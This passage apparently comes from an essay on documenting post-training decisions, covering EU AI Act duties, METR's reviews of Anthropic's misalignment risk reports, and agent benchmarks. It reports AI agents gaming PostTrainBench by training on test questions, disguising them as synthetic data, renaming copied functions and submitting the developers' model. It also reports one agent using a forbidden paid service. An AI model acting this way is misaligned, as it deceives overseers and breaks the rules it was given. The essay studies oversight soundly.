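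Outsiders can download Olmo 3's training data and its checkpoints from after SFT, preference tuning and RL. They can then rescore each stage, or remove a dataset and retrain from an intermediate checkpoint. They can also test for faults that the developers never considered, as the course project on reward-seeking did. But they can't repeat the choice between the two limits on answer length during RL, because it depended on undesirable behaviour that the team didn't describe.

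### What European law requires

Most companies release much less than this, but the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep some internal technical documentation. According to Annex XI in *AI Act Documents*, this includes training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the provider designed the model to optimize for.

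A decision to leave out a reward could count as a key design choice, but Annex XI doesn't explicitly require an account of rejected options, so a provider could explain the rewards it used without mentioning the ones it dropped. Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems such as software for screening job applicants, also requires a description of any trade-offs in the technical solutions a provider adopted to comply with the Act, according to the text from the AI Act Service Desk, but this wouldn't cover a trade-off between mathematics scores and a pleasant tone.

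The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, turns the Annex XI list into a standard form with an entry for how and why the provider made its main design choices in training. For the most capable models, signatories must also explain to the Commission's AI Office why they consider severe risks acceptable. A team could meet both requirements without recording the runs, the noise in the results or the disagreements behind an ordinary launch.

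Providers give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public doesn't see it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* separately lists information for companies that build products on a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore find out whether a provider recorded a rationale, but it will have more trouble judging whether the rationale is good, because the Act sets no standard for how much evidence a design choice needs.

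Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company post-trains another's model. Teichmann (2026) distinguishes the providers of foundation models from the companies that fine-tune, integrate or deploy them, and argues that those who design and train the models should bear the upstream duties of transparency and safety. Fine-tuners have a practical reason to want this transparency, because without it they may add a reward similar to one that the original provider dropped for encouraging flattery.

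### What outside reviewers can establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk. The reviews concern catastrophic harm rather than wordiness or tone, but they show how much an outsider can learn from a company's own account.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

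Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing, and they say they didn't change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A review like this can establish whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion, but it can't establish that the evidence is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's particular training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown and pervasive misalignment. Reviewers can't test that claim directly from a document, because they would need to know which data and rewards the company had used or dropped, and ideally to retrain a model with some of them changed.

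To help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, Anthropic surveyed staff about their use of the model. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it, but would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

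Anthropic gave METR more access for a November 2026 assessment, sharing extensive private data, and this led to a more specific disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that models from July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company and outside reviewers can therefore disagree about whether a threshold has been reached, even when the company set it in advance.

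Readers didn't get the same access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where its conclusions depended on hidden material, so they know how much they are taking on trust. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even METR couldn't settle every question by seeing it.

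Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. Most launch decisions lack such claims too. An auditor could check a statement that a candidate model flattered users in fewer than 6 per cent of 1,500 answers, but couldn't do much with a statement that the model "felt better".

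### AI agents that do post-training

Rules and records will matter more as AI agents take over post-training, because an agent can try many more recipes than a person can read about. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one of four small base models, one GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. The agents received no starting code or data. The rules prohibited training on test questions, handing in a different model and altering the scoring program. An LLM judge checked for the first two, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

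In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the developers' own post-trained versions. Part of the gain over the base models was easy to get, since showing them a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised their average to 18.1.

The average also shows how a weighted total can behave in unexpected ways. Each test's weight is proportional to

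1 / (developers' score − base model's score),

so tests on which post-training usually adds little count for more. BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, has the lowest weight of the seven, about 7.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 raised it from 1.5 to 75.9, which accounts for more than a third of the agent's whole gain.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, with more recent agents.

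| Test | Developers' version | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
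| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

Each agent trains a separate model for each test, so its column describes seven different models, while the developers' version is a single model that has to do everything. An agent told to raise one score has no reason to leave out a method that makes the model wordy or flattering. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents can improve a score, not whether they can tell when to reject an improvement.

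The agents in the March study mostly made conventional choices. All of them relied mainly on SFT, and only the Claude agents tried RL, always after SFT and with a simple check for correct answers. The agents put their effort into the data and settings instead, sometimes writing ten versions of a training script.

The agents also cheated in the extended evaluation, where the judge flagged 23 cases of forbidden data or models. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had the most, with 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Some agents trained directly on test questions. Others wrote the questions into scripts as "synthetic" examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developers' finished model after its own attempts had failed.

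An agent could know a rule and still break it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. More than four hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see. Other cases are more ambiguous. The same agent often trained on BFCL's test questions, but the dataset's publishers had stored them under the label "train".

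The judge found many of these cases because the agents left scripts, comments and data behind. In one comment, an agent identified two training examples as exact copies of test questions 69 and 70. This is a reason to keep detailed logs, but an agent that expects someone to read its comments may write them more carefully. An auditor should therefore also compare the training data with the test questions.

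*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that add more structure to the agents' work and score better on PostTrainBench. DataMaster arranges alternative datasets in a tree and stores findings from each attempt. AutoTrainess makes planning, training, evaluation and logging separate steps with fixed constraints. These findings and logs are close to the decision records a human team would keep, although nobody has shown how much they contribute to the higher scores.

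PostTrainBench does not test this judgment, but researchers could do so by asking an agent to raise a model's mathematics score without making the model more flattering or its answers longer. They could hide the tests for flattery and length from the agent, and give it a dataset that raises the mathematics score but makes the model flatter its users. A good agent would find the problem and leave the dataset out, or at least report the trade-off.

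### Objections to rules and records

Goodhart's law applies to decision rules as much as to rewards. If a team limits flattery to 6 per cent, for example, researchers will adjust their candidates until flattery measures 5.9. A team can watch for this by checking whether candidates bunch just below the limit. It can also keep a held-out test of flattery and replace it regularly. Testers remain useful because a researcher can't easily optimize for an objection nobody has raised yet.

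A more basic doubt is that experienced testers may recognize a bad model without being able to say what is wrong with it. Requiring them to fill in a form could make them report only the problems they can name. A team can still record their verdicts without reasons. If testers estimate how likely users are to complain, the team can later compare those estimates with what happened. After a few dozen launches, it would know whose estimates to take seriously, though an outsider still wouldn't learn why a particular model felt wrong.

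Companies also worry, with some reason, about trade secrets. A list of failed rewards would save a competitor months of work. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company can partly address this by showing the full record to a reviewer. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and judged whether the redactions were reasonable.

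A company could also prove when it set a threshold without publishing it. On the day it writes a record of the threshold, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that reveals almost nothing about the text but changes if anyone edits the text. A reviewer who later reads the record could recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The company would have to number its records, because otherwise it could write several with different thresholds and show the reviewer only the convenient one.

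Published cases are also a biased sample. Companies explain a launch when it fails in public, but they seldom announce a candidate they blocked. Even Marin's list, which people curate by hand, leaves out experiments with no run or report. In the invented example with 1,000 candidates, suppose the company launches all of them and publishes a post-mortem for each of the 50 bad ones. Readers would see that testers had objected to 60 per cent of those 50 and might conclude that testers are usually right. They would not see the 95 objections to sound models, so they couldn't work out that only 24 per cent of objections were correct.

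The GPT-4o update's post-mortem is one such account, so it can't show how often OpenAI should listen to its testers. Companies could provide that evidence without revealing their training recipes if they published each year how many candidates their testers objected to, how many of those they launched anyway, and how many of the launched ones later needed a fix or a rollback. Figures for the blocked candidates would take more work, because someone would have to keep testing models the company had decided not to release.
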